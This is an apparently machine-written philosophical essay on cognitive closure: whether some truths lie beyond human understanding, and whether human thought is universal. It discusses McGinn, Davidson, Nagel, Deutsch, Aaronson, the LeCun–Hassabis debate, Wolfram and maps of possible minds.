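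If McGinn is right, higher intelligence alone would not let us explain consciousness. He says our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still fail, as long as they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. He even suspects that the explanation is simple, since consciousness seems to have appeared early in evolution. On his view, what a mind can understand depends on what kind of mind it is, and making it more intelligent does not necessarily let it understand more.

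McGinn also distinguishes relative closure from absolute closure. A problem is relatively closed if some minds can solve it and others cannot. Elementary arithmetic is an example, because humans can do it but armadillos cannot. A problem is absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it. McGinn leaves open which of these applies to consciousness. Absolute closure would not support the claim about reach, because no other mind could explain consciousness either.

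Fodor, reviewing McGinn's essays in the London Review of Books, agreed that consciousness is deeply puzzling but was less sure than McGinn that humans could never explain it. Pessimists point to a long history of failure, while optimists reply that other problems seemed hopeless until someone had a good idea. Fodor also asked how an explanation that only God could understand differs from no explanation at all. One answer is that a mind with the explanation could use it. For example, it might correctly predict which brain injuries would leave a patient conscious, and people could check the predictions without understanding how it made them.

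### Davidson, Nagel and truths nobody could translate

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a more general reason for doubting that any truth lies outside our concepts. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he asked what it would mean for another group to have concepts so different from ours that we could not translate their language. As Edward reconstructs the argument in *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009), Davidson holds that saying the group's beliefs "fit reality" in their own way is only a metaphor for saying they are true. A different conceptual scheme would then be a set of largely true beliefs that we could not translate. He thinks this makes no sense, because we have no understanding of truth apart from translation.

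Davidson drew here on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that an account of truth for a language must say when each of its sentences is true. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. The words "snow is white" translate the German sentence into English. Someone who could not translate a sentence could not complete such a statement for it, and Davidson concluded that they would not know what it meant to call the sentence true.

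Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) with an analogy to people who have a permanent mental age of nine and can never understand some truths that other adults can. There could also be beings as far above us as we are above those people, able to understand truths that we never could. If the people with a mental age of nine decided that nothing existed beyond what they could conceive, they would be wrong, and we could be making the same mistake.

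The dispute depends on who "we" are and on what counts as conceivable. Edward notes that Nagel never defines "us", and takes it to mean people whose mental faculties are not dramatically better or worse than Nagel's own. Someone who has never seen snow may be unable to conceive of it falling, but they could learn to, so falling snow is possibly conceivable by them. A truth is beyond us in Nagel's sense only if nobody could come to understand it without dramatically better faculties. If surgeons rebuilt a person's brain and the person then understood such a truth, this would not show that the truth had been within human reach, because the person would no longer be one of us.

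Edward agrees with Nagel that some truths might be beyond us, but he thinks Nagel argued for this badly. Nagel's analogy with a mental age of nine explains why the view is intuitive, but Davidson already knew that he was departing from an intuitive view. Davidson's reason for doing so came from Tarski, and Nagel never discussed it. Edward compares Nagel's argument to arguing against determinism by explaining why people find it natural to believe in free will.

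Edward offers a different case. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The players explain that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board, but the child cannot follow. Tests show that the child can understand forced checkmates only in simple positions and will never understand one like this, despite having every concept the explanation uses, such as "king" and "move".

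A truth could therefore be beyond every human in two ways. It could require a concept that no human can form, or it could combine familiar concepts in a way too complicated for any human to follow. Davidson's argument, if it works, excludes only truths of the first kind. Edward points out that Davidson could accept that superior beings know truths we can translate into English but never understand.

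Davidson's argument probably does not exclude even that much. Suppose visitors exchange signals that nobody can translate, and after certain signals they always leave an area days before an earthquake that no seismologist predicted. People would have good reason to think that those signals contained true information. Davidson could say that people had now translated part of the message, roughly as "an earthquake is coming". But the visitors' reasons for expecting the earthquake would still be untranslated, and their repeated correct predictions would be evidence that those reasons were good. Davidson's argument is more convincing against a language that people could not connect to anything, since they would have little reason to call it a language.

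### Having a theory without being able to picture it

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understand": the representational sense, which is having an accurate and coherent account of something, and the psychological sense, which is finding a theory intuitive. A historian can have a perfect intuitive grasp of Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, even though it is false. Conversely, Vlerick and Boudry say, people may possess a true theory that nobody can grasp intuitively.

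Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of overlooking the possibility that people could find the correct theory of consciousness but never feel satisfied by it. He concludes that the theory is out of reach because consciousness is so baffling, when at most he has shown that the theory would never feel satisfying. This is a fair criticism of his appeals to bafflement, but it is less fair to his argument about how people form concepts, which does concern whether they could ever arrive at the theory. Vlerick and Boudry say they have shown only that McGinn's case fails, not that the human mind is open to everything.

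Boudry and colleagues illustrate the difference with the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Few people, if any, can picture one, but people can still work out how many corners and edges it has. Four numbers, each 0 or 1, specify a corner, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 corners. An edge joins two corners that differ in exactly one of the numbers, so four edges meet at each corner. Multiplying 16 by 4 counts every edge twice, once from each end, so there are 32 edges.

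Quantum mechanics, the physics of very small things, is a more demanding test. It gives each way an event can happen a number called an amplitude, which can be negative or even complex. To find the probability of the event, physicists add the amplitudes and square the size of the total. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two routes, with amplitudes of ½ and −½. The amplitudes add up to zero, so the particle never arrives. If an experimenter blocks one route, the square of the remaining amplitude is ¼, so the particle arrives a quarter of the time, even though it has fewer ways to get there.

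A schoolchild could do this arithmetic, but it is very hard to imagine what the particle is doing. Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, yet the physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it. Vlerick and Boudry conclude that people can represent the quantum world even if they can never grasp it intuitively.

Whether this is enough depends on what a theory is for. Boudry and colleagues say that physicists do not even try to agree on a true picture of a quantum state. One version of the mathematics describes states with amplitudes and another uses Wigner functions, which resemble probabilities but can be negative, yet both give the same predictions. People have arguably mastered the quantum world if a theory only needs to predict what happens, but not if it must also describe what is there. On the second view, quantum mechanics could even count as a possible case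 of closure.

Intuition can also improve. Boudry and colleagues report that a beginner in quantum mechanics has to calculate even trivial results, while an expert can often sense that a conclusion is wrong before working out why. Experts develop this intuition partly through metaphors. Physicists once compared the atom to the solar system, which people had found hard to believe in until other comparisons helped them. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect any limit to be gradual, with progress becoming slower and requiring more resources but never reaching a definite stopping point.

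### Thinking with tools and with other people

Most arguments for closure concern a single brain working alone, but people rarely do science that way. Boudry and colleagues point out that writing stores more than anyone can remember, and that climate scientists use computer models to calculate what no unaided person could. Such tools could help the child in Edward's example. Suppose the losing player always had 30 possible replies. A forced checkmate in four moves allows three replies before the end, so the game could go 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 ways. With a list of them all, the child could check that each one ended in checkmate. The child would know that the players were right without having the whole plan in mind at once.

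Mathematicians have been in a similar position since at least 1976, when a proof that four colours are enough for any map relied on a computer to check many cases. A longer proof might have ten billion steps, each simple enough for a student to verify. A student who checked one step per second without stopping would need about 317 years. A thousand students working eight hours a day could finish in just under a year.

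People would have checked all of this proof between them, though no single person would have surveyed it. Boudry and colleagues say something similar about the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, which the scientific community understands in every detail although probably no single scientist does. The claim that some truths are beyond human reach is almost certainly true already if it means beyond the reach of any one person. But long proofs and large experiments are no evidence that some truths are beyond all of humanity with all its tools.

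Tools help most when people already have the right concepts but have too much to remember or calculate. A thousand students can divide up the steps of a proof because each of them understands what a step is. Dividing up the work would not help Humean minds discover molecules, because none of them could form the concept of a molecule. A defender of closure can therefore accept everything that Boudry and colleagues say about long calculations.

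In their best reply, they imagine extraterrestrials who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that humans could never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics, because human brains had evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity. The prediction would have been wrong, although human biology has changed little since. Mathematics gave people concepts that nothing in their daily lives would have suggested.

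The example shows that it is easy to underestimate what a kind of mind can learn. But a history of science can only include ideas that people eventually had. Any ideas that no human could form would be missing from it, and the history would look just as successful without them.

### Wolpert's doubts about mathematics and language

Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, asks whether mathematics and language themselves have limits. All human mathematics, like human language, consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite set. "1 + 1 = 2" is a string of five symbols, and a proof is a finite list of such strings. Wolpert finds this suspicious, because people developed language to talk to one another, and it would be very lucky if the same form could also express everything about reality. He imagines an ant that can describe the world only in terms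 of pheromone trails and is proud that they describe everything it knows about.

Wolpert also considers the paramecium, a single-celled organism that cannot answer questions about physics or even conceive of a question. He asks whether understanding reality requires something that is as basic as questions and answers but that humans cannot imagine.

Some of Wolpert's reasons for expecting such limits come from biology. Brains use a lot of energy, so he expects natural selection to have given people few abilities beyond those that helped them survive. He also gives a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Every other species lacks some of the abilities needed to understand physical reality fully, so humans probably do too. Wolpert mentions the mathematician Laplace's rule that if all n cases so far have had some feature, the next will have it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). With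 a billion species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion. But the same calculation would make it almost certain that humans can't do algebra, since no other species can. The rule is unreliable when there is already good evidence that the next case is unusual.

Wolpert's point about finite strings is harder to dismiss. He asks what mathematics would be like if it included infinitely long proofs, or proofs whose steps formed a continuous curve instead of a list. Mathematicians already study systems in which a single sentence can be infinitely long, but they describe these systems in ordinary finite sentences. Wolpert says such descriptions let people refer to these structures but not hold them in their minds.

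Pointing is sometimes good enough. Nobody can write out all the digits of pi, but a short formula determines every one of them. In any given language, though, most real numbers have no description of their own, because there are more real numbers than finite strings. A mind far more intelligent than ours would face the same limit if it also worked with finite strings. The limit would support the claim about reach only if some other possible mind could work with infinite strings. Wolpert mentions proposals for computers that could do so, but nobody has built one.

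Wolpert suggests six ways people might learn whether there are things they cannot conceive of. They might build a computer more powerful than any that the standard theory of computation allows, or extend their own abilities with new information systems and brain implants. They might learn to communicate with other intelligences on Earth, such as whales, or with extraterrestrials. Or they might ask their successors, which could be AI systems or organisms designed by people. He thinks successors with far greater cognitive abilities will probably arrive within 50 to 100 years.

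Asking would not be enough, because people would need a reason to believe the answer. Wolpert also mentions that events that seem random to us might be predictable to a mind with better concepts, and people could check such predictions. If another mind could say exactly when a particular radioactive atom would decay, physicists could confirm its predictions with a clock. They would then know they were missing something, although it might be information they could learn to collect.

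His example of AI systems is less convincing. He expects networks of them to make automated contracts with one another, and argues that nobody will be able to compute in advance what these networks will do. But being unable to predict what the networks will do does not necessarily mean being unable to understand it. If the outcome is uncomputable in the usual mathematical sense, the AI systems cannot compute it either.

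### Telling a closed problem from a hard one

A long history of failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that it is beyond human understanding. Mathematicians tried for more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem before Andrew Wiles succeeded in the 1990s. McGinn himself says that past failure to explain consciousness is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

People can also be ignorant for reasons unrelated to how they think. Vlerick and Boudry say that closure must come from the mind itself, must hold in principle and must be complete. Our location prevents us from observing events beyond the edge of the visible universe, and a more capable mind in the same place could not observe them either. Wolpert's example is the number of cells in a particular dinosaur. We will never know that number, but anyone can understand the question and what an answer would look like.

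Boudry and colleagues say that anyone who declares a problem closed must prove that no possible combination of tools, including tools not yet invented, would bring people closer to solving it. Few claims about the abilities of any animal could meet that standard. People are confident that dogs will never understand electrons, even though nobody has tried every possible way of teaching them. A fairer standard would require good evidence instead of proof.

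A mind's limits are easier to find from outside it. People can see that a Humean mind is closed to molecules because they have the concept of a molecule themselves. They cannot do the same for a concept that no human has. They can still refer indirectly to what the concept would describe, as McGinn does when he speaks of whatever property explains consciousness, but this does not tell them whether they could learn to grasp it. Boudry and colleagues think this puts McGinn in an awkward position, because to know that humans can never explain consciousness, he would need to know a good deal about what the explanation is like.

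Better evidence would probably require another mind that already had the concept and could show, by results people could check, that it understood something they did not. People would then need to try to learn the concept, with as much time and help as they wanted, and fail. Even then, they might have failed because the teaching was bad or the lesson was too long for anyone to finish.

Gene therapy improved squirrel monkeys' colour vision when practice had not, which suggests a way to reduce that doubt. Suppose people failed for years to learn a concept from a mind that clearly used it, and then some of them learned it from the same lessons soon after a change to their brains. Bad teaching could not easily explain that difference. If the change had only improved their memory, the concept might just have been too complicated for them before. But if other people with equally good memories still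 could not learn it, that would be strong evidence that ordinary human minds were closed to it.

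## Whether human thought is already universal

Some writers think that people can already understand anything that any mind could understand. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist Deutsch (2019) argues that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory that technology can remove. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would be a machine that thinks as broadly as a person. If Deutsch is right, no other mind could understand things that people can't, and other minds could surpass ours only by working faster or remembering more.

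### How a person can run any program

In the 1930s, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape. A fixed list of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which rules it uses next. Turing showed that one such machine could imitate all the others. If someone writes another machine's rules on its tape, it looks them up and follows them. This ability to carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, is called computational universality.

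With a pencil and enough paper and time, a person could run any program that a computer can run. Suppose someone gives you the digits 1 0 1 1 and tells you to start in "state A" and read from left to right, switching between A and B at each 1 and doing nothing at each 0. You would go to B, stay there, return to A and finish in B. For longer programs, you would also write things down and come back to them later, but no single step needs to be harder than these.

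At one step per second, you would need almost 32 years to do what a computer that performs a billion steps per second does in one second.

Strictly speaking, a person is universal only with unlimited paper. The computer scientist Wolfram (2025) says in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that adults can hold perhaps five or seven chunks of information in working memory, and that this is one reason people can't generally run code in their heads. Another computer scientist, Aaronson (2011), asks in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* why pencil and paper should count as part of the human intellect if a computer does not.

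### Deutsch's argument

In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch divides his argument into hardware and software parts. He argues that the brain is a universal computer, so its hardware limits people only in speed and memory. If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, he says, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He accepts that some computations would still take longer than the age of the universe.

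The hardware part rests on a claim about physics. In an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch says that a computer program could in principle imitate everything physical objects do, in as much detail as anyone wanted. Any alien or artificial mind is a physical object, so some program would imitate it, and a universal computer could run that program.

Deutsch told Patel that the astronomer Martin Rees disagrees and thinks extraterrestrials might understand something that we cannot, just as we can understand quantum mechanics and apes cannot. In Rees's view, the extraterrestrials' brains might contain hardware suited to concepts we lack. Deutsch replies that any such part of a brain could only be a computer that exchanges signals with the parts around it, so engineers could build a device that sent the same signals and connect it to a human brain.

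The software part comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing explanations and then criticising them. Deutsch thinks this implies that every thinking being must create explanations in fundamentally the same way. He considers humans "universal explainers" because they already use this method.

Deutsch also argues that early humans could copy a complicated skill, such as lighting a fire, only by guessing why another person was cutting a groove in the wood or gathering dry kindling. People invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years, so he thinks the ability to guess such reasons spread because it preserved useful skills. The same ability later produced science. If this history is right, an ability can be far broader than the use that made it evolve. That weakens the argument that brains which evolved for survival can understand only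 what helped people survive, but it does not show that human understanding has no limits.

### Running a program without understanding it

The instructions about states A and B determine whether a row contains an odd number of 1s. It does if you finish in B. You could follow the instructions correctly a thousand times without knowing this, so being able to run a program does not guarantee that you understand what it does.

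The philosopher John Searle used a similar case in his Chinese Room argument. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following rules for manipulating the characters. Searle concluded that a computer could hold a conversation without understanding anything. Some critics reply that the person, the rules and the paper might together understand Chinese even though the person does not. Even if that reply defends the possibility of computer understanding, it does not help Deutsch, because his argument requires the person to understand.

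In a more extreme case, Aaronson supposes that two people would never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits (0s or 1s) before one was convinced that the other was conscious. A finite table could then list every possible conversation up to that length and the next reply in each. The table would be far too big to fit in the observable universe, but in theory a computer could pass for a human by looking up replies in it. Aaronson concludes that anyone who thinks computers could never do this must appeal to the time and memory required, because computability alone does not rule it out. A similar table could list an alien's replies, and a person could use it to answer exactly as the alien would without ever learning what the replies meant.

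Deutsch could answer that the alien's program should go into the person's brain instead of onto paper. But he also told Patel that an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. If we count what a brain could understand after being changed, then apes can understand quantum mechanics as well as we can, so this answer doesn't show that humans, as they are now, could understand everything.

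Deutsch thinks humans, unlike apes, already have the program for creating explanations, so they can learn new ideas without brain surgery. His argument therefore depends on whether guessing and criticism can reach every explanation. A mind could go on guessing forever and still never make certain guesses. Deutsch says nobody could prove, from the initial state of a program that really thinks, what it will never think. Even if he is right, that would not mean the program will eventually think of every explanation.

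Patel asked whether the theory applies to everyone. He said that 21–24% of Americans were at the lowest level in a national literacy survey and could not do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said that they could learn about quantum computing unless their brains were damaged. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. This makes the theory hard to test, because if someone tries for years to learn a concept and fails, a defender can always say that the person lacked the right background or did not want it enough.

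According to Fourmilab's review of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, people can in principle explain everything by persisting with guesses and criticism or by building the necessary tools. These tools include computers and perhaps "our own intellectually transcendent descendents". If whatever such descendants understand counts as human understanding, the theory is easier to believe, but it no longer conflicts with the claim that other minds could understand more than ours.

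### What a lifetime allows

Even if a person could understand anything in principle, some things might take too long to understand. Aaronson argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to whether something is computable and too little to how the work needed grows with the size of the problem.

One of his examples comes from a 1956 letter in which the logician Kurt Gödel asked how hard it is to find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer could check every possible string of up to n symbols to see whether any is a valid proof. If each symbol is a 0 or a 1, the number of strings doubles with every extra symbol.

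| Length of proof | Strings to check | Time at a billion strings per second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 symbols | about 1 billion | about 1 second |
| 50 symbols | about 1 quadrillion | 13 days |
| 100 symbols | about 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Aaronson says that with 1,000 symbols, the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer finished. Computer scientists call this growth exponential and generally regard methods whose work grows this way as inefficient. They consider a method efficient if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². An n² method would need only 10,000 steps for a problem of size 100.

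For problems like this, more speed therefore helps much less than a better method. If each added symbol doubles the number of possible proofs, a computer a million times faster could search for proofs only about 20 symbols longer in the same time, because 20 doublings multiply a number by about a million.

The pigeonhole principle shows how much a method can matter. People see at once that if 1,001 pigeons have to fit into 1,000 holes, at least two must share. Aaronson reports that when researchers gave such problems to the logic-solving programs of the time, the programs tried one arrangement after another without identifying why none could work. There are 10³⁰⁰³ possible arrangements. Another mind might see patterns that we miss, as the programs missed this one. But it might also be able to explain them to us, since the reason the pigeons don't fit takes only a sentence to explain.

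Computational complexity probably limits other minds too. Checking a proof line by line is fast, but finding one can take a huge search. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check also has an efficient method for finding them. It was unsolved when Aaronson wrote, but he said essentially all specialists assumed the answer was no. If they are right, no mind that works like an ordinary computer has an efficient method for all such problems, however intelligent it is. Such a mind could still have efficient methods for many problems that people find hopeless.

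Aaronson suggests that the definition of knowing something should include how long a person takes to answer questions about it. Knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge means having a method for answering a large range of questions in a reasonable time. Many people can quickly work out that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591, although the two answers contain the same information. By this definition, a person who spent a lifetime working through the first few seconds of an alien's thoughts would not know what the alien knew.

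### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, told a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He said human intelligence is highly specialised and people only think of themselves as general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence".

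Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he said that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, so in theory they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun had used chess as an example of human weakness, because people can't remember enough possible continuations to play well. Hassabis thought it more remarkable that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess and built 747s.

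LeCun was mostly describing what people can do with the memory they have, while Hassabis was describing what they could do with as much memory as they needed, so their views are compatible. However, Hassabis's claim that a Turing machine could *learn* anything computable goes beyond universality. A universal machine can run any program it is given, but to learn, it would also have to find the right program.

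LeCun also has a mathematical argument. He supposes that the eye sends the brain a million signals, each either on or off, and that the brain answers a yes-or-no question about each pattern of signals, such as whether it shows a face. A rule that gives an answer for every pattern is a function. There are 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with 301,030 digits, and each can have either answer, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. LeCun estimates that a brain could implement at most about 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) of them, a tiny fraction. Describing 100 trillion connections with 32 bits each takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, which allow 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different descriptions.

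For example, five yes-or-no signals form 2⁵ = 32 patterns, so a table with 32 rows can describe any function of them. Each row contains a yes or a no, which gives 2³² possible functions, or about 4.3 billion. If 20 bits are enough to describe a machine completely, there are at most 2²⁰ such machines, about a million, and each computes one function. Machines of this size can therefore compute at most one in 4,096 of the possible functions.

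To cover every function, a machine would need 32 bits, one for each row of the table. No machine could have enough bits for much larger inputs. Aaronson cites an estimate that no observable process could involve more than about 10¹²² bits. A 21 by 21 grid of black or white squares can form about 6 × 10¹³² patterns, so its table would have more rows than that limit. Every physically possible AI is therefore narrow by the same measure as humans. Giving a brain a million times as many connections would hardly change the result, because 3.2 × 10²¹ is still tiny compared with a number that has 301,030 digits.

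Almost all of the functions that brains miss have no pattern. Some functions of five signals are easy to describe, such as "yes if at least three signals are on". But any one language for describing functions has far fewer short descriptions than there are functions. Fewer than one function in 2,000 has a description of 20 bits or less, and more than three-quarters need at least 30 bits, almost as many as the whole table. The table for such a function looks as if it was filled in by tossing coins, and no mind could find a rule that explains it because no such rule exists.

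LeCun's count is therefore poor evidence for the claim about reach. Some of the missing functions may have patterns that people could never recognise, but the count does not show whether any do. It also leaves out pencil and paper. Anyone with the right 32-row table can compute any of the 4.3 billion functions by looking up the answer.

### Whether learning requires specialisation

The following year, LeCun and three co-authors developed his position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival and that people mistake this collection of skills for generality. Walking feels easier than chess, yet computers mastered chess long before robots could walk well. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant only compared with other people, since an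 ordinary programmer can now write a program that plays much better than he does.

Goldfeder and colleagues are unconvinced by Hassabis's point about Turing machines. They doubt that brains are approximately universal, and say that even if brains were universal, real limits of time, memory and attention would let people handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

They also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that no single learning method is best for every problem. Suppose a learner sees the correct answers for 31 of the 32 patterns the five signals can form and has to guess the last one. Two functions fit those 31 answers, one that gives yes for the last pattern and one that gives no. Whatever the learner guesses, it is right for one function and wrong for the other. Averaged over all 4.3 billion functions, a brilliant learner is right half the time, the same as one that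 always guesses yes.

The theorem gives every function equal weight, and almost all functions have no pattern to learn. A learner that looks for simple patterns gains nothing in that average, but it could do well at many different tasks in a world where simple patterns are common. Some measures of intelligence give simple environments extra weight for this reason. The theorem shows that every learner must favour some possibilities over others, but not how broad a learner can be in the world we live in, or how broad humans are.

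Goldfeder and colleagues' second reason to specialise is that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks gives almost none to each. But this assumes that every task needs its own share. Someone who learns long multiplication can multiply any two numbers without learning each answer separately. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when they share a structure, but point out that tasks can also interfere with one another.

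Their best example is AlphaFold, which became very good at predicting protein structures by specialising in that one problem. They say that the same AI should not both predict protein structures and fold laundry. But they allow that a single system might match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. Such a system would look general from the outside. They would rather judge an AI by how quickly it learns useful new tasks, including tasks no human can do.

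### Individual humans as the standard

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, use a standard of generality that is much easier to meet. As Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, they require strong performance in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They do not require perfection or mastery of everything, because no person has either. Nor do they require every ability found in nature. People cannot control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, but nobody takes this as proof that people lack general intelligence.

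Johnson's essay describes three levels of evidence for general intelligence. The lowest includes ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The middle level includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make. The essay says that the best large language models have reached the lower two levels, and concludes that these models have general intelligence if individual humans do.

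Chen and colleagues set aside the view that humans lack general intelligence without trying to refute it. In a passage quoted in the online commentary *February 4, 2026* (2026), they call this view "coherent and philosophically interesting" but too remote from most discussion of AI. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes them for shifting from general intelligence to AGI as if the two terms meant the same thing.

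Their standard is sensible for deciding whether a machine is as general as a person, and people who demand that an AI know everything are asking for more than any human can offer. The standard can show whether a machine exceeds the human level, but not how far beyond that level intelligence can go. The standard that LeCun applies to humans has the opposite fault. If being general means handling every computable task with limited resources, nothing is general, and the word can't be used to distinguish people from even very simple machines.

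### What a larger brain might gain

Wolfram asks what would change if brains like ours had many more neurons. He thinks universality is too common to explain what is special about brains, because many simple systems in nature can perform computations as sophisticated as any. Brains do something narrower, turning a large amount of information from the senses into a small number of decisions.

To do this in time, they need shortcuts. Someone adding up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can do 999 additions, or multiply 1,000 by 1,001 and halve the result to get 500,500. For many processes, Wolfram says, there is no general shortcut, and the only way to find out what happens is to go through every step. But he argues that these processes always contain some features that a mind can predict more quickly. He calls these features pockets of reducibility, and he thinks of scientific progress as discovering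 more of them.

Wolfram expects that a bigger brain could keep more of these shortcuts in mind at once. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, while artificial neural networks can form millions of internal groupings that resemble concepts, most of them unnamed. A bigger brain might have words for many of these, so it might say in one word what takes us a phrase, although its language would take longer to learn and could be less flexible. More working memory would let it follow sentences with more nested clauses. It might also control machines with too many moving parts for us. People can fly helicopters, but Wolfram says they never managed to control four-rotor drones until computers took over most of the control.

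Of the gains a bigger brain might bring, greater abstraction matters most for the claim about reach. People build abstract ideas on top of one another, as mathematicians did when they went from numbers to functions and then to spaces of functions. Wolfram thinks a bigger brain could probably go further. It could also notice connections between distant subjects that no one person could learn enough to see. He says this could take such a brain "beyond us" in a fundamental way. A team of people might still find some of these connections, but only if the right specialists happened to talk to each other.

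These are informed guesses, and Wolfram often presents them as such. The comparison with animals is also less clear than it looks. Cats and dogs have smaller brains than ours and no language like ours, but he admits that they may lack language partly because they can't physically speak. He suspects that some things would be too hard for brains of any size. Most people find combinators, a way of writing computations without familiar concepts such as numbers, almost impenetrable, and he doubts that a larger brain of the same type would find them much easier.

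Wolfram imagines that people listening to a bigger brain might be like a dog that hears a conversation about philosophy and recognises only an occasional "sit" or "fetch". His own experience gives some reason to think people could understand more than that. He says most higher abstractions do not feel different in structure once he understands them, because the same patterns of reasoning still work. Several ideas in the programming language he has developed over four decades seemed strange to people at first, but people now need only education to learn them.

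## How large and varied the space of possible minds is

Wolfram's imaginary bigger brain would work much like a human one. Supporters of the claim about kind need to show that minds can also work in very different ways, and that humans cover only a little of this variety.

### Maps of possible minds

Sloman proposed in 1984 that people should study how systems resemble and differ from one another instead of trying to sort everything into minds and non-minds. According to Yampolskiy, Sloman expected a space with many discontinuities, rather than one sharp line between minds and other things or a gradual transition from one to the other. For example, an engineer can make a thermostat more accurate in steps as small as you like, but would have to add a new part to enable it to compare two plans before acting.

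Authors have classified possible minds in very different ways. Yampolskiy sorts them by their origin (evolution, design, copying from an existing mind, or pure chance), by what they know at the start, and by their goals. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which *Artificial Fun* quotes, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, two minds could be equally good at chemistry and want to use it for entirely different things, so classifying minds by ability alone would not distinguish them.

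*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) plots human-likeness and capacity for consciousness on separate axes. A brick is in the bottom left corner because it has neither. The bottom right corner, which Shanahan calls the void of inscrutability, is for things that are highly conscious but nothing like us, and it is empty.

Shanahan leaves that corner empty because he holds, following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that the word "conscious" gets its use from people's lives together in a shared world. If something behaved in ways as complex as a whole society's but nobody could make sense of it, the word would not apply, and Shanahan would put it near the brick. He adds that a third axis, for complexity, might separate it from the brick again. The empty corner therefore doesn't limit how strange an intelligent system could be. Shanahan calls the chart philosophically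 problematic and says its purpose is purely rhetorical.

Measuring likeness to humans also makes humans the reference point. Two minds can be equally unlike ours and still be very unlike each other, just as two towns can be 100 miles from London in opposite directions. A talk synopsis from AISB (2026), a British society for AI researchers, recommends mapping the properties of minds without giving priority to the human one. It warns that people may otherwise see too much of themselves in AI and come to think of human thought as machine-like.

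### What human brains have in common

Yudkowsky's main reason for drawing all of humanity as a dot comes from genetics. A complicated organ needs many genes that work together. Suppose one needed six genes, and a tenth of the population had each gene, independently of the others. Only one person in a million would have all six, and that person's children would usually inherit an incomplete set. The genes would rarely help, so natural selection would not make them more common. A complicated adaptation can therefore develop only if each gene becomes nearly universal before other genes depend on it, which means almost everybody has the adaptation by the time it is finished. People can differ in how well a part of the brain works, but nobody should have a complicated part that most people lack.

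The rule has exceptions. Males and females of the same species can differ greatly, and some male giant cuttlefish mimic females to get past larger rivals. But each animal in such species usually carries most of the genes for every form, and a few genes or the conditions it grows up in determine which form develops. A gene also doesn't have to be almost universal before genes that depend on it can spread. If 20% of a population has one gene, a second gene that depends on it still helps a fifth of its carriers, which may be enough for it to spread. The rule is looser than Yudkowsky makes it, but it is still a good reason to think humans share one basic brain design.

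This reasoning implies that human minds form a tight cluster, but not how much space surrounds them. It applies equally to any other species that reproduces sexually, so dog minds and octopus minds would each form a tight cluster too.

### What engineers could change

Evolution builds brains through small changes, most of which have to be useful or at least harmless when they appear. Engineers can alter many parts at once and do things to a program that nobody can do to a brain, so they might reach designs that evolution never could.

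A large language model produces text in pieces called tokens, with a separate computation for each. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, points out that an operator could stop the model after any token, use the computer for something else, and resume later without changing a word of the answer. A brain has to keep up with the world, so a child paused just before catching a ball would miss it. Shanahan adds that people can rewind a conversation with a model to an earlier point and take it in a different direction. He thinks of the model as playing many characters at once, all consistent with the conversation so far, because chance affects which words come next.

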